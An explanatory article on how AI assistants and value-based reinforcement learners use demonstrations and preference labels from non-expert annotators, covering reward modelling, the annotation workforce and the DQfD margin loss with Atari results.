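# Learning from non-expert demonstrations and annotations in the training of AI assistants

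## What are demonstrations and preference labels, and who supplies them?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are large language models, which are programs that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. A developer first trains such a model on a very large body of existing text, a stage called pre-training. The resulting model is capable but not yet an assistant. Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a pre-trained model tends to reproduce the patterns of its training text, including harmful and biased ones. Developers therefore train it further on data that people make for the purpose. Some of this data shows what a good answer looks like, and the rest records what people thought of answers that a model had produced.

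Many of these people are not experts in the subjects they write about or judge. How much that matters depends on how training uses their work.

A person with a cold has just taken two paracetamol tablets and asks an assistant whether they can also take a sachet of cold remedy. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so the two together can exceed a safe dose, and too much paracetamol damages the liver. In a good answer, the assistant tells the person to check the packet for paracetamol and not to take the sachet if it contains any. In a bad answer, the assistant warmly says that the tablets and the hot drink are different products and can be taken together. Someone who doesn't know that cold remedies can contain paracetamol might well prefer the bad answer.

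### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded example of a person (or a model) doing the task, used as a target to imitate. If a pharmacist writes the good answer and the developer stores it with the question, that pair is a demonstration. Anyone who supplies demonstrations, preference labels or ratings for training is an annotator. "Expert" and "non-expert" describe an annotator relative to a task. The pharmacist is an expert on the paracetamol question but may well be a non-expert on a question about tenancy law.

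Language models use demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to give high probability to the demonstrated responses. The rule by which a system chooses its next action or output is its policy, written π. For a language model the policy is a set of probabilities over the next piece of text, given the question x and everything written so far. If the demonstrated answer consists of the pieces y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the training minimises the loss

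L = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Suppose the pharmacist's answer begins "Check the packet", and the model at first gives the word "Check" a probability of 0.05. That word adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the word adds only about 0.7. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is medically sound, so if a non-expert had written the bad answer, training would have made that answer more probable just as efficiently.

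Another family of systems handles demonstrations differently. In reinforcement learning a system acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy so as to collect more of them. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the customary notation: s for a state, a for an action, r for a reward, and γ for the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A value-based learner estimates a Q-value for each action, meaning the total discounted reward it can expect after taking that action in that state:

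Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

It then picks the action with the highest Q-value. For example, a simple helpline program might either answer the cold sufferer at once or ask which remedy is in the cupboard. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. If an immediate answer is right six times in ten, its Q-value is 0.6. If asking always leads to a correct answer one turn later, and γ is 0.9, the Q-value of asking is 0.9, so the program asks. Engineers can feed demonstrations to such a learner through a margin loss, which pushes the demonstrated action's Q-value above the others. Language-model assistants generally choose their words using a set of probabilities, which is itself their policy, rather than by comparing Q-values.

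### Preference labels and the reward model

A preference label is a judgement that one of two outputs is better, or that they are equally good. Our annotator now sees the good answer and the bad answer side by side and marks one as better, without writing anything herself.

The usual way to train on such marks is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne divides it into four steps. Annotators rank outputs by some criterion. Where several people ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. The developer then trains a reward model, which assigns any output a score, on the combined rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until it produces outputs that the reward model scores highly. (Some related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language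 model on the preference labels themselves.)

The step from marks to scores relies on a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, state it in its standard form. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = logistic(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

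If the packet-checking answer scores 2.1 and the friendly wrong one scores 1.0, the difference is 1.1. Since e^−1.1 is about 0.33, the probability that the packet-checking answer is preferred is 1/1.33, or about 0.75. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 102.1 and 101.0 would also give 0.75, because the probability depends only on the difference.

In training, the developer uses the formula to find the scores that make the observed labels most probable. If three annotators in four choose the packet-checking answer, the best-fitting difference is ln 3, or about 1.1, in its favour. If three in four choose the friendly answer because they don't know what is in the sachet, the best-fitting difference is again about 1.1, but in favour of the answer that could put someone in hospital. Reinforcement learning then steers the assistant towards that answer.

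The formula also treats a minority vote as chance variation around a shared scale of quality, whatever the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption on two collections of human preference labels, one of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each and one of about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed on 39 per cent of the pairs in the first and 24 per cent in the second. When the researchers examined samples of these disagreements by hand, more than three quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague question. Errors in the responses played a part in 14 per cent of the disagreements in one collection and 24 per cent in the other. A developer who tries to identify non-experts by their disagreement with other annotators will therefore mostly find people with different tastes. The reward models that the researchers trained also reflected these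 disagreements poorly. On pairs in the first collection that most annotators had called a tie, a model trained on majority votes still gave its favoured response an average 0.66 chance of being preferred, compared with 0.79 on pairs where annotators clearly agreed.

### Three abilities that share the name of expertise

A developer that calls its annotators experts may mean any of three abilities, and a person can have one without the others.

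The pharmacist can do the task, which here means writing a correct and readable answer from scratch. A nurse who would struggle to write that answer may still be able to judge quickly which of two answers is safe. Following the labelling instructions is a separate skill. If the developer's guidelines tell annotators to mark down any answer that names a dose without telling the reader to check the packet, a conscientious student with no medical training could apply that rule more faithfully than a pharmacist who finds it fussy.

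The common checks on annotators do not measure all of this at once. Coyne names two: comparing an annotator's labels with "gold" labels that the designers supply, and measuring how often annotators agree with one another. The first shows whether an annotator has understood what the developer wants, but it tests knowledge of paracetamol only if whoever wrote the gold labels had that knowledge and used it. Agreement can be high even when everyone is wrong, since five lay readers may all like the friendly answer. Which ability a developer should select for also depends on what annotators' judgements are supposed to be for, which is disputed.

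Preference labels appeal largely because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A lay annotator who would never have thought of the sachet's ingredients can see that one answer mentions them and the other contradicts it, and can choose between the two after a minute's reading. Judging is even easier in programming, because a machine can do much of it by checking whether the code runs. There is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertising text, and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site about the people who now do this work, treats software as the exception for that reason.

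But the advantage can vanish. If both answers leave out the sachet's ingredients, the comparison gives the lay annotator no hint that anything is missing, and she needs the same knowledge to notice the gap as she would have needed to write the answer. A correct conclusion can hide bad reasoning, too. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, ran into this while building a test set for reward models at Meta. For college-level questions in 30 subjects, they drew ten responses per question from one model and paired a response that reached the right answer with one that did not. They then had subject experts, recruited through the data company Surge AI at $250 an hour, read the reasoning. The experts found flaws behind so many of the right answers that the researchers threw out 40 per cent of the samples, and the same share again in mathematics. An annotator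 with only the answer key would have passed every one of them. (These were labels for testing reward models, and the money that a developer will spend on a few thousand test items is no guide to what it spends on training data.)

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's judgement of whether a response was correct matched their judgement of its overall quality almost perfectly. If so, an annotator who overlooks the mistake in the friendly answer probably prefers that answer, rather than just scoring it a little too high. Yasunaga and colleagues guarded against part of this problem for general prompts by having three annotators each record whether the first response was correct, whether the second was, and only then which was better.

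Developers also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a particular task. For example, an expert might write that a good answer must mention the paracetamol in cold remedies, and a non-expert or a model can then check for it. The expert supplies the expertise by writing the list, so the checker only has to follow instructions well. However, careful checking cannot make up for a criterion that the expert forgot to include.

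### Who does the work

Annotators come from a range of occupations. Some are crowdworkers, who do short tasks on open online platforms such as the British site Prolific. Others are trained contractors who work on longer assignments for outsourcing firms. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) credits much of ChatGPT's fluency to thousands of workers hired by companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote what a helpful assistant would say and scored the model's attempts. Developers find credentialed specialists, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, mostly through brokers. The developers' own staff write the instructions and often the gold labels. Users' questions become training prompts, and some developers have also trained on users' ratings, which has caused distinct kinds of failure. Models now produce a good deal of the data that people once wrote.

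The developers of two early assistants chose their annotators differently. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in 2022, OpenAI screened candidate labellers for agreement, including agreement with its own researchers. Anthropic, which trained an assistant on crowdworkers' preference labels the same year, largely did not. In Coyne's terms, screening for agreement suits a developer that wants annotators to apply its judgement to cases its staff have no time to review. It makes labels more consistent and excludes some careless annotators, but it also excludes some people who disagree for good reasons. Neither policy selects for subject knowledge. A candidate could agree with OpenAI's researchers on everything and know no more than they did about the ingredients of a cold remedy.

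### The turn to specialists

By 2026 developers were paying directly for subject knowledge. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. 凤凰网 traces the change to a worry, which had emerged more than a year earlier, that progress was about to level off. Chatbots trained on general ratings had become good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much real work. AI companies responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in all to write strict, detailed standards for doing a job well.

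The article follows one of these workers, under the pseudonym Katya, who had been a freelance journalist and then a content marketer until AI automated much of that trade. On her first project for the broker Mercor, several hundred people invented questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. Each finished item was a demonstration with its own rubric. A single task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training. The project stopped without warning after two days. On her next one, she rated chatbots' conversations with real users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be practising their English.

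The available figures suggest that the specialist workforce is large. Experts now make up 30 per cent of Prolific's participants, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* summarises a Fast Company interview in which Mercor's chief executive said its network holds more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers. He also said that demand from the laboratories is three to four times what Mercor can supply. About 30,000 professionals work on Mercor's platform in a given week, according to company figures reported by 凤凰网.

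Pay also rises with expertise. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's compilation of data from job sites puts simple annotation at $12 to $25 an hour and work for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance at $75 to $200. *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, mentions up to $350 an hour for a psychiatrist who writes clinical scenarios and grades models' answers against medical standards. General tasks at Mercor, such as reviewing AI-generated search results, pay about $50.

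Most of these numbers come from firms that sell specialists' time, and they cover headcount and wages, so they are not evidence that the labels improved. bianet's *Humans in the machine*, which describes how these firms recruit and manage people, gives some reason to doubt that they did. Candidates sit a video interview with an AI avatar that assesses pacing and enunciation as well as technical depth, and experienced applicants with doctorates complain that they cannot work out why some people pass. One communications specialist passed and had settled into the work when the client sharply cut the time for each task, withheld pay for work that ran over, and tripled the number of people on the project. A pharmacist working under those conditions still knows about paracetamol, but she may not have time to read both answers to the end.

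General contractors have continued to rate specialist material. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on internal guidance for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that evaluated answers from Google's Gemini. Under the old guidance, raters were to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise for it, such as in coding or mathematics. Under the new guidance, they were not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their field. They could still skip prompts that were missing much of their information or that contained harmful content requiring special consent forms. One contractor objected that he had thought the point of skipping was to pass the prompt to "someone better".

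So a rater with no medical background who was given our paracetamol question could no longer pass it on. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* raises the concern that wrong answers on healthcare would get through more easily, since these contractors assess truthfulness, among other things. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. If this is accurate, the ratings are used for evaluation and not as training labels. Google's defence also assumes that raters can separate style from substance and that somebody reads the notes. That separation is hard to maintain if people's judgments of quality follow their judgments of correctness as closely as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

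### Models as annotators

At least one developer now has models, rather than people like the pharmacist, write most of its demonstrations. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, a model with freely downloadable parameters. Reflection trained two specialised versions and then merged them. For the version that handles coding, mathematics and long tasks, an earlier Reflection model generated the demonstrations, and the company filtered them for correctness and quality. For the conversational version, the company took real users' questions from a public collection and had models play both sides of the dialogue for up to 32 turns. Handwritten examples appear, mixed with synthetic ones, in the data that teaches Beam to identify itself as Beam. That data makes up about half a per cent of the conversational training examples.

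Cost is presumably one reason for this, but for some behaviours a human would be the wrong source of demonstrations. Reflection wanted Beam to decline factual questions that it could not answer reliably. An expert can write the correct answer to such a question but cannot know whether Beam would have got it right. Reflection therefore put each question to an earlier version of the model 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort, and built its demonstrations from the results. About two thirds of the demonstrations were refusals to guess, and one third were correct answers.

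Developers very likely use more model-written demonstrations than they did in 2022, but Beam's mixture describes only one model at one date, so these figures can't show how fast the share has grown across the industry.

Reflection AI still used human preference labels in training Beam, but their role changed to calibrating two models: a judge that compares versions of Beam, and a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Every two weeks the company collected new labels on responses to 200 to 300 prompts. Five annotators saw each pair of responses, rated them on nine attributes, including correctness, focus and tone, and stated an overall preference. The calibrated judge predicted that Beam would win 56.5 per cent of comparisons against a rival model, and Beam won 56.3 per cent when human raters judged.

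That is close agreement with the raters, but it does not show that a pharmacist would agree. For each pair, Reflection took the average of the three annotators, out of five, who agreed most as the true label. If one of the five knows what is in the sachet and the other four do not, this rule tends to drop her vote, and the reward model then applies the majority's preference to far more answers than the five annotators read.

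## How does a value-based learner use demonstrations?

The helpline program that chooses between answering and asking could learn everything from its own rewards, but many callers would get bad advice while it learned. Demonstrations shorten that period by giving the program a tolerable starting policy, which it then improves using rewards.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) presented DQfD, a method that much later work builds on. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had in mind systems such as data centres and vehicles. These often have no accurate simulator where a learner can fail safely, but they do have records of how a previous human or machine controller ran them.

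DQfD builds on the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that takes in the current state (for an Atari game, the last four frames of the screen) and outputs a Q-value for every available action. The learner saves each step in a replay buffer as a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. To train the network, the learner draws small batches of saved transitions from the buffer and adjusts the network to reduce a loss on them.

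The basic loss is the temporal-difference loss, or TD loss. It compares the Q-value of the action taken with a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

TD error = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

If the network values a move at 2.0, the move earns a reward of 1, and the best next action is worth 1.5, then with γ at 0.99 the target is 2.485 and the error is 0.485. The loss is the square of the error. (DQfD uses a "double" version, in which the current network picks the best next action and an older copy supplies its value. With a single copy, the values tend to creep upwards.)

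### Why temporal-difference learning drifts on recorded data

In the first of DQfD's two training phases, the learner doesn't act. It makes 750,000 updates, each on a batch of demonstrations. Applying the TD loss alone to these recordings, as if they were the learner's own experience, would be unsafe because of the "max" in the target.

In the game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Suppose the human in the recordings always moves left when the ball comes down on the left. The data then show what happens after moving left on those screens, but not after moving right. The network still outputs a number for moving right, based on its random starting weights and what it has learned from other screens.

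For example, on the second of two successive screens, the network might value moving left at 0.5 and moving right at 3.0. If moving left on the first screen earns no immediate reward, its target is 0.99 × 3.0, or 2.97. Training therefore raises the value of the first screen to match a guess about a move that nobody made, and the inflated value then spreads to the screen before it. Hester and colleagues describe such values as ungrounded. A learner playing for itself would soon move right, miss the ball and correct the 3.0. During pre-training, it can't try that move, so the error continues to spread.

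### The margin loss

The remedy is the margin loss, a supervised loss with this formula:

J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the action the demonstrator took, and l is the margin, which is 0 for the demonstrated action and a positive number (0.8 in DQfD) for every other action.

Suppose the human moved left, and the network gives left a Q-value of 2.0, staying still 1.5 and moving right 2.3. Adding a margin of 0.8 to the two actions the human didn't take raises staying still to 2.3 and moving right to 3.1. The largest of the three numbers is now 3.1, so the loss is 3.1 − 2.0 = 1.1. To reduce it, training raises the value of left and lowers the value of right. The value of staying still doesn't affect the loss at this point, because it isn't the largest after the margin is added.

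The loss reaches zero when the value of left exceeds that of every other action by at least 0.8. If the other two values stay fixed, left must rise to 3.1. If left rises by 0.55 and right falls by 0.55, they meet the condition at 2.55 and 1.75. If moving right were not an option, left would have the highest value at 2.0, but the loss would still be 0.3 because staying still has a value of 1.5. Once the gap is wide enough, the margin loss has no further effect on that screen unless another update narrows the gap.

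This also corrects the TD target. When the demonstrated action has the highest value on the second screen, the "max" selects that action, and the recordings contain evidence about its consequences.

The formula contains no reward, so it favors a clumsy human move as strongly as a brilliant one and can work against a better action the learner finds later. The E in a_E stands for "expert", but the calculation is the same whoever was playing. Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, used DQfD to train five simulated drones to defend an airport. They took human demonstrations from non-experts because experts are hard to get. Demonstrations from trained agents, alone or mixed with the human ones, helped the drones learn faster. Letting a person correct an already trained agent worked even better.

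### The other losses

The margin loss isn't enough on its own either, because it depends only on the gaps between actions' Q-values. Adding 100 to every Q-value on one screen leaves the loss unchanged. A network trained only on this loss could copy the human and still have Q-values unrelated to future reward, or to one another from screen to screen. Once the learner began to act, TD updates would have to start from those arbitrary values. The one-step TD loss ties each state's values to those of the next, so that rewards can later improve them.

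One-step updates are slow, however, because each one moves a reward at the end of a long sequence back by only one state. To speed this up, DQfD adds a ten-step TD loss, whose target is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards plus the discounted value of the best action in the state reached after them. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at the tenth step immediately adds 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, to the target. When demonstrations are few, this carries the human's rewards back to the earlier moves that led to them.

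The last term, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights in the network. Its purpose is to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits the quirks of a small set of recordings and does badly on anything else. The full loss is

J = J_one-step + λ₁ J_ten-step + λ₂ J_E + λ₃ J_L2

with λ₁ and λ₂ both set to 1 and λ₃ to 0.00001.

### Acting without forgetting the human

After pre-training, the learner starts to play. On about one step in a hundred, it acts at random instead of following its Q-values. It stores its own transitions in the replay buffer alongside the demonstrations and keeps training on both. When the buffer is full, new transitions replace the learner's oldest ones, but the demonstrations stay permanently. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrations, so the learner doesn't imitate its own moves.

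DQfD also samples demonstrations more often than their numbers alone would warrant. It gives each transition a priority equal to the size of its last TD error plus a constant, which is 0.001 for the learner's own transitions and 1.0 for demonstrations. It then samples transitions with probability proportional to their priority raised to the power 0.4. If a demonstration and one of the learner's own transitions both have a TD error of 2, the demonstration is only about 1.2 times as likely to be sampled, but if both errors are zero, it is about 16 times as likely. The larger constant therefore matters most for demonstrations that the network already predicts well, which would otherwise rarely be sampled.

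This mechanism sets the mix of old and new data without a fixed ratio. In most of the games that Hester and colleagues plotted, the share of demonstrations levelled off. In the hardest games, Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, it grew during training. Hester and colleagues attribute this growth to the learner reaching new screens, where the demonstrations became useful again.

### Where the margin loss came from

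DQfD took its margin loss from a 2014 paper. Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*, began with a strict rule: in every recorded state, the expert's action must beat all others by the margin. They then noted that an expert might be suboptimal, in which case the best possible policy would break the rule. So they allowed violations and charged a price for them. Minimising that price along with the TD error amounts to adding a weighted margin loss, the form that DQfD uses. (They credit the margin term itself to earlier work on imitation.)

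Despite that allowance, Piot and colleagues tested only perfect experts. They produced the demonstrations by computing the optimal policy for 100 small, randomly generated decision problems and for a simulated drive on a busy three-lane highway. On the randomly generated problems, a learner that combined demonstrations with transitions from a program that acted randomly did better than both a learner that used only the random transitions and one that only copied the expert.

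*Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, a slightly earlier paper by Kim, Farahmand and colleagues, also used imperfect demonstrators. It combined the same kind of margin constraint with value learning in a simulated car that had to reach and hold a target speed. In one test, the demonstrator acted at random half the time. A learner trained only to copy it did badly, while the combined learner and an ordinary reinforcement learner both performed well. When the demonstrator acted at random a quarter of the time, the combined learner outperformed the ordinary one.

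Kim and colleagues set the weight on the demonstrations by hand, at 1 for an optimal demonstrator and 0.01 for a suboptimal one. The learner tolerated bad demonstrations partly because the researchers had already adjusted for their quality. DQfD instead gives its margin loss a weight of 1 in every game, however well or badly the human played.

### The Atari experiment

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 randomly chosen Atari games. A human player played each game three to twelve times, for up to 20 minutes each time. These sessions produced 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game, about a thousandth of the experience the learner then gathered by itself. Collecting even these small datasets takes someone's time. Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* that the learner ask for a demonstrated action only in states where its Q-values are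 unusually uncertain, and reported faster learning from the same number of demonstrations.

DQfD also scales rewards differently from DQN. DQN normally caps every reward at 1, so a reward of 25,000 points in the game Private Eye counts the same as a reward of 10. A human player can see the difference, so DQfD instead uses a logarithm of the reward, which turns those two rewards into about 10.1 and 2.4.

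"Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations" compared DQfD with two other learners. The baseline was a strong version of DQN that used the same reward scale and ten-step targets but no demonstrations. The imitation learner trained only on the demonstrations and never played.

DQfD's advantage was clearest early in training. It outscored the baseline on 41 of the 42 games over the first million steps, and the baseline needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. This may well be the most important result for a system that has to learn on real equipment. But it is weak evidence of final skill, because DQfD had already had its 750,000 updates on human play when the baseline started with no training.

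Hester and colleagues count 14 games in which DQfD learned to beat the best human demonstration. One of them, Amidar, is marginal, because DQfD's average in their score table is 2,325 and the human's best game scored 2,341. The imitation learner did not match the best demonstration in any game, and DQfD outscored the imitation learner in all but three games: Pitfall, Private Eye and Solaris.

The demonstrations made the largest difference in games where rewards are hard to find by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. The baseline averaged 0.1 points and DQfD averaged 4,638, although the human demonstrator never scored below 32,300. In Hero, DQfD scored 105,929, compared with 22,290 for the baseline and 99,320 for the best demonstration. In Private Eye, DQfD scored 42,457 and the baseline scored 154, but plain imitation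 scored slightly more than DQfD, so reinforcement learning seems to have added nothing beyond imitation.

### Which parts of the method matter?

Hester and colleagues removed two of the losses, one at a time, on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the margin loss, the learner started much lower and improved more slowly, as expected from the argument about ungrounded values. Removing the ten-step loss hurt starting performance nearly as much. They argue that all four losses are critical during pre-training, but they did not report separate tests for the one-step loss or the L2 penalty, and they tested the other two losses on only two games.

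*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* also compares DQfD with three simpler ways to use the same recordings. The first, replay-buffer spiking, puts demonstrations in the buffer at the start, treats them as ordinary experience and lets new data overwrite them. The second, human experience replay, keeps the demonstrations and mixes them into every batch, but has no supervised loss. It comes from Hosu and Rebedea's *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), which mainly proposed starting the learner from positions that a human had reached. That method requires a game that engineers can reset to any point.

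The third was Accelerated DQN with Expert Trajectories (ADET), which Lakshminarayanan, Ozair and Bengio presented at a workshop in 2016. In its original form, it took demonstrations from a trained DQN and did no pre-training. It replaces the margin loss with cross-entropy, the same −log probability that supervised fine-tuning uses for language models. The standard way to turn the three Breakout values into probabilities is to raise e to each value and divide by the sum of the results. This gives the demonstrated move a probability of about 0.34 and a loss of about 1.08, close to the margin loss of 1.1. If that move's value rises to 3.1, the margin loss falls to zero, but the cross-entropy is still about 0.50. Training with cross-entropy therefore keeps widening the gap between the demonstrated move's value and the others, but more weakly as the gap grows.

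DQfD beat all three other methods on both games, even though Hester and colleagues gave the others prioritised replay and ten-step targets to make the comparison fairer. DQfD and ADET did much better than the two methods without a supervised loss. On these games, using a loss that favours the demonstrated action mattered more than keeping demonstrations in the replay buffer.

Keeping the recordings after pre-training may also matter. In *Exploring demonstration pre-training with improved Deep Q-learning*, Pettersson, Westphal and Riveiro used human play only for pre-training, then discarded it. This helped in a car-racing game but hurt in Space Invaders, where the learner seemed to lose its human-like habits, such as the order in which it shot targets, as training continued. Their learner also explored differently from DQfD, so the missing recordings may not be the only cause of the forgetting.

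Replay-buffer spiking looks much better in the setting its inventors designed it for. In *BBQ-Networks*, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a dialogue program to book cinema tickets for simulated users. The program chose among 39 actions, such as asking for the date or naming a cinema. A successful booking earned 40 points, a failure cost 10, and each turn cost 1. A learner that explored at random never made a successful booking in thousands of dialogues, so it could not learn from the 40-point reward.

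The buffer was filled with 100 dialogues from a simple rule-based program that succeeded only 18.3 per cent of the time. The best learner later succeeded in about 50 per cent of dialogues, and an ordinary DQN in about 27 per cent. Even one successful dialogue could be enough to start learning, and adding more did not reliably help.

The demonstrator here was worse than either learner became, and about four in five of its dialogues presumably failed. Lipton and colleagues used no imitation loss, so the failed dialogues entered the buffer with their low rewards, and the learner could use them to learn what doesn't work. A margin loss would have pushed the learner towards the actions in all 100 dialogues, including the failures. Whether a bad demonstration helps or harms therefore depends partly on the loss engineers apply to it.

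### When the human was a weak player

The Atari scores give a rough picture of weak demonstrators. In 12 of the 42 games, the baseline, which used no demonstrations, scored higher than the human's best game. Each learner's score is the average over its best stretch of three million steps, across four runs.

| Game | Best human score | Baseline | DQfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 22,400 | 303,375 | 920,214 |
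| Fishing Derby | 20 | 28.6 | 38.4 |
| Defender | 18,700 | 24,559 | 27,952 |
| Breakout | 79 | 275.0 | 308.1 |
| Crazy Climber | 61,600 | 136,828 | 151,910 |
| Up N Down | 16,080 | 82,139 | 82,555 |
| Boxing | 15 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 51,688 | 50,200 |
| Kung Fu Master | 25,920 | 32,212 | 29,132 |
| Enduro | 803 | 2,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | 0 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 101,340 | 19,123 |

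DQfD beats the baseline on six games and trails it on six. In Atlantis it scored about 41 times the human's best, so a poor demonstrator doesn't necessarily limit what the learner can achieve. In Pong, where the human never won a game, DQfD won comfortably but by less than the baseline. In Video Pinball it scored less than a fifth of what the baseline did and fell short of the human's best, so the learner doesn't always overcome a poor player's influence.

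The table doesn't show whether bad demonstrations held DQfD back in Pong and Video Pinball. Each game has only one human player, so Pong and Atlantis differ in the game itself as well as the quality of play. DQfD also differs from the baseline in its pre-training, L2 penalty and priority bonus, any of which might help in one game and hurt in another. Eight of the 12 gaps are smaller than 15 per cent. The even split also isn't limited to games with weak players, since DQfD leads on 14 of the other 30 games and trails on 16.

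A proper test would keep the game and the learner fixed and vary the teacher. In *ZPD Teaching Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Seita, Chan and colleagues (2019) did this for nine Atari games. ZPD stands for "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the range of problems that a student can solve with guidance but not alone. For each game, they trained a DQN for six million steps and saved 23 snapshots along the way. Each snapshot served as a teacher, and they ranged from a near-beginner to the fully trained player.

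A new student then learned from its own play and a teacher's in equal parts, with DQfD's margin loss on the teacher's moves. Some students always had the highest-scoring teacher. Others had a teacher that was a fixed number of snapshots ahead of their own current level, or one picked at random from the better snapshots. By average reward, the highest-scoring teacher did not produce the best student in any game. The teacher ten snapshots ahead produced the best student in four games, the one five ahead in three, and the random choice in two. Over the last 100 episodes, the highest-scoring teacher produced the best student only in Pong, where nearly all the methods did equally well, including one that began with a teacher losing by about 17 points.

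In Breakout, the students of the strongest teachers did worst. Seita and colleagues noticed that a well-trained player often gets stuck bouncing the ball in the same pattern as it tries to reach the last few bricks. They suggest that a beginner learns little from such screens, which it rarely sees in its own games. A top-scoring player may therefore be a poor source of demonstrations for a beginner that can't yet return the ball.

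They also found that DQfD's weight of 1 on the margin loss was too large. The best weight was 0.1 in six games and 0.01 in three, perhaps because teachers' moves made up half of every batch. Any comparison of good and bad demonstrators therefore depends on how strongly the loss pushes the learner to copy them.

The ranking of teachers is based on only two runs per method. The teachers were all programs of the same design as the student, and the selection rules matched each student with a teacher at its own level or above until the student outperformed all of them. The experiment is good evidence against simply picking the highest-scoring teacher, but it did not test learning from a human who plays worse than the student.

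## What happens when a value-based agent's human teachers perform poorly?

In the Breakout example, the network's value of 2.3 for moving right was an untested guess. Suppose the guess is correct, and the human's move, left, is truly worth 2.0. Even if the learner has tried both moves often enough to find this out, it may still keep moving left.

To see why, leave out staying still, and give the learner squared TD errors on both moves plus a margin loss with DQfD's weight of 1 and margin of 0.8. Training then minimises

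(Q_left − 2.0)² + (Q_right − 2.3)² + [Q_right + 0.8 − Q_left]

where the bracket counts only while it is positive. Raising Q_left by a small amount always reduces the bracket by that same amount. It also increases the squared error, at a rate of twice the error. The two effects balance where 2(Q_left − 2.0) = 1, so Q_left settles at 2.5. By the same reasoning, Q_right settles 0.5 below its true value, at 1.8. The gap of 0.7 is still short of the margin, so the bracket stays positive and the learner keeps choosing the worse move.

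With a weight of λ, each estimate shifts by up to λ/2, so the difference between them changes by up to λ in favour of the demonstrated move. The learner therefore keeps the worse move whenever the true gap is smaller than λ. If moving right were truly worth 3.5, the estimates would settle at 2.5 and 3.0, and the learner would move right. A smaller margin wouldn't change the threshold, because the push stops only once the demonstrated move is ahead.

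The calculation assumes a table with a separate entry for each value, whereas changing one weight in a neural network changes many values. It also assumes that training samples both moves equally often and that the TD targets equal the true values. If training sampled the move to the right nine times as often as the demonstration, the threshold would fall from 1 to about 0.56. It would never fall below 0.5, however often the learner moved right, because each use of the demonstration still inflates the value of moving left. Adding DQfD's ten-step loss would halve these thresholds, provided its targets also equalled the true values.

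Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) ran into a similar conflict in robotics with a learner that trains its policy directly. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* reports that a plain imitation loss stops the policy from improving much beyond the demonstrator. A value-based learner can get past this limit when a large enough difference in reward outweighs the margin loss. This may have happened in Atlantis, where DQfD far outscored its human player.

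### Nine Atari games without the score

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations with preference labels. They trained agents with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD) on nine Atari games but hid the score, so the agents' only rewards came from a reward model. A poor teacher could therefore mislead an agent through both the moves it copied and the rewards it pursued.

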